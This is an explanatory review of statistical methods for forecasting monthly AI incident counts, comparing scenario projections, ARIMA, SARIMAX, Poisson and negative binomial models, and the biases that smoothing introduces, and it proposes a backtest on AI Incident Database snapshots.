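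Cebrian and colleagues present three scenarios for 2030. The monthly incident count passes 2,500 if growth is unchecked, reaches about 1,000 in the middle scenario, and falls below the current level under strong regulation. From a base of 500 a month at the end of 2023, the first two imply growth of about 31 and 12 percent a year. An exponential smoothing model fitted to one series gives a single central forecast, so the gap between the scenarios comes mainly from assumptions about regulation. They report no backtest and assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

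It is hard to tell from later data which scenario is closest. In Stanford HAI's chart of the same monitor, the monthly count peaks at 435 in January 2026, about half of the 844 that Cebrian and colleagues found two years earlier. The counts differ at least partly because Cebrian and colleagues include hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, while Stanford HAI's link to the data selects only incidents. Anyone checking the forecast would need to download the same categories that Cebrian and colleagues used and allow for any revisions to the data.

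The same paper gives an example of a level shift that no smoothing method could have foreseen. Cebrian and colleagues used a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts (messages written to get around a chatbot's safeguards) to project how the number of such prompts would have grown without a ChatGPT update in June 2023. The actual number fell after the update. They compare the update to regulation, but one company's change to its own product is weak evidence of how laws would affect incidents across the industry.

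### Vulnerability sightings

The clearest account of ARIMA failing on sparse counts comes from cybersecurity. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) forecasts daily sightings of individual software flaws. A sighting is a public sign that people are discussing or exploiting a flaw, such as published attack code. Many of the series covered only 10 to 30 days and were mostly zeros with occasional bursts, like incident counts for a new type of AI harm.

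The first model was SARIMAX, which adds seasonal terms and outside variables to ARIMA. The seasonal version produced nonsensical forecasts. Dropping the seasonal terms and modeling ln(*x* + 1), where *x* is the daily count, improved the forecasts slightly. Adding a score for the severity of the flaw helped little, because the score hardly changes from day to day and the model therefore cannot learn its effect.

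The intervals remained extremely wide because their limits are calculated on the log scale and then exponentiated to convert them back to counts. If the forecast is 5 sightings and the standard deviation of the error is 1.5 on the log scale, the upper limit is 6 × e^(1.96 × 1.5) − 1, or about 112, and the lower limit is about −0.7. The transformation keeps forecasts above −1, but they can still be negative, which is impossible for a count.

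Poisson regression gave more stable forecasts, especially with weekly totals, and it ruled out negative counts. It can still fail at turning points. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy hid the data after November 1, 2025 for one flaw, the model overestimated the later sightings. Because the regression uses a logarithm, it projects a short rise forward as exponential growth. For example, sightings that double daily from 2 to 4 to 8 lead to a forecast of 8,192 ten days later.

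As a remedy, they suggest checking whether recent sightings are rising or falling, then fitting an S-shaped curve if they are rising and a decaying exponential if they are falling. They say this rule would have chosen the decay curve for the flaw where Poisson regression failed, but they already knew by then that sightings had dropped. For very short series, they recommend a rolling average or exponential decay rather than SARIMAX.

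The evidence for all these rankings is charts for three flaws, with no table of errors and no baseline. The charts are good evidence that SARIMAX intervals can become useless on ten days of sparse data, but much weaker evidence about whether Poisson regression would beat persistence or simple exponential smoothing.

### Smoothing counts before ARIMA

There appears to be no published test of smoothing incident counts before fitting ARIMA. The hackathon team instead put splines inside its count model, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest capping extreme spikes before modeling but do not measure the effect. Stanford HAI plots a six-month moving average of the OECD counts. In January 2026 the average was 326 and the monthly count was 435, so a forecast starting from the average would have begun 25 percent below the latest value.

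Smoothers that resist outliers also underestimate sparse counts. A three-month running median is zero unless at least two of the three months have an incident. For independent Poisson counts with the self-driving average of 0.59, the smoothed series averages only about 0.45, so an ARIMA model fitted to it would forecast about 22 percent too few incidents. LOWESS with bisquare weights has a milder version of the same bias. If the curve is near the average, LOWESS gives almost no weight to a month with four incidents, although a safety regulator would most want to know about that month.

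A benchmark score far above the trend may be a grading error that the next test will correct, whereas an incident that really happened stays in the count, and removing it makes the forecast too low. Duplicates, and single events that editors split into several entries, do inflate the count, but it is better to fix them in the records than to smooth the counts.

A count model can include a smooth trend without altering the data. The regression becomes

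ln *μ*ₜ = *s*(*t*) + ln *E*ₜ

where *s*(*t*) is a spline with a penalty for bending. The spline smooths the average, and the Poisson or negative binomial distribution describes how recorded counts vary around it, so the intervals keep the variation that smoothing the data first would remove. The choice of penalty and the behavior of the curve at the end of the series remain as difficult as they are for scores.

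The AI Incident Database has saved weekly snapshots since March 2021, which makes a fair comparison possible. A researcher could take the monthly deepfake counts as they stood at each forecast origin and forecast the next month using persistence, simple exponential smoothing, ARIMA on raw counts, ARIMA on smoothed counts, and negative binomial regression. The researcher should measure errors against the counts recorded after a fixed delay, such as six months after each month ends, so that the totals are equally complete. Origins from December 2021 to November 2025 would give 48 one-month-ahead forecasts, enough to detect large differences between the methods but probably not small ones.
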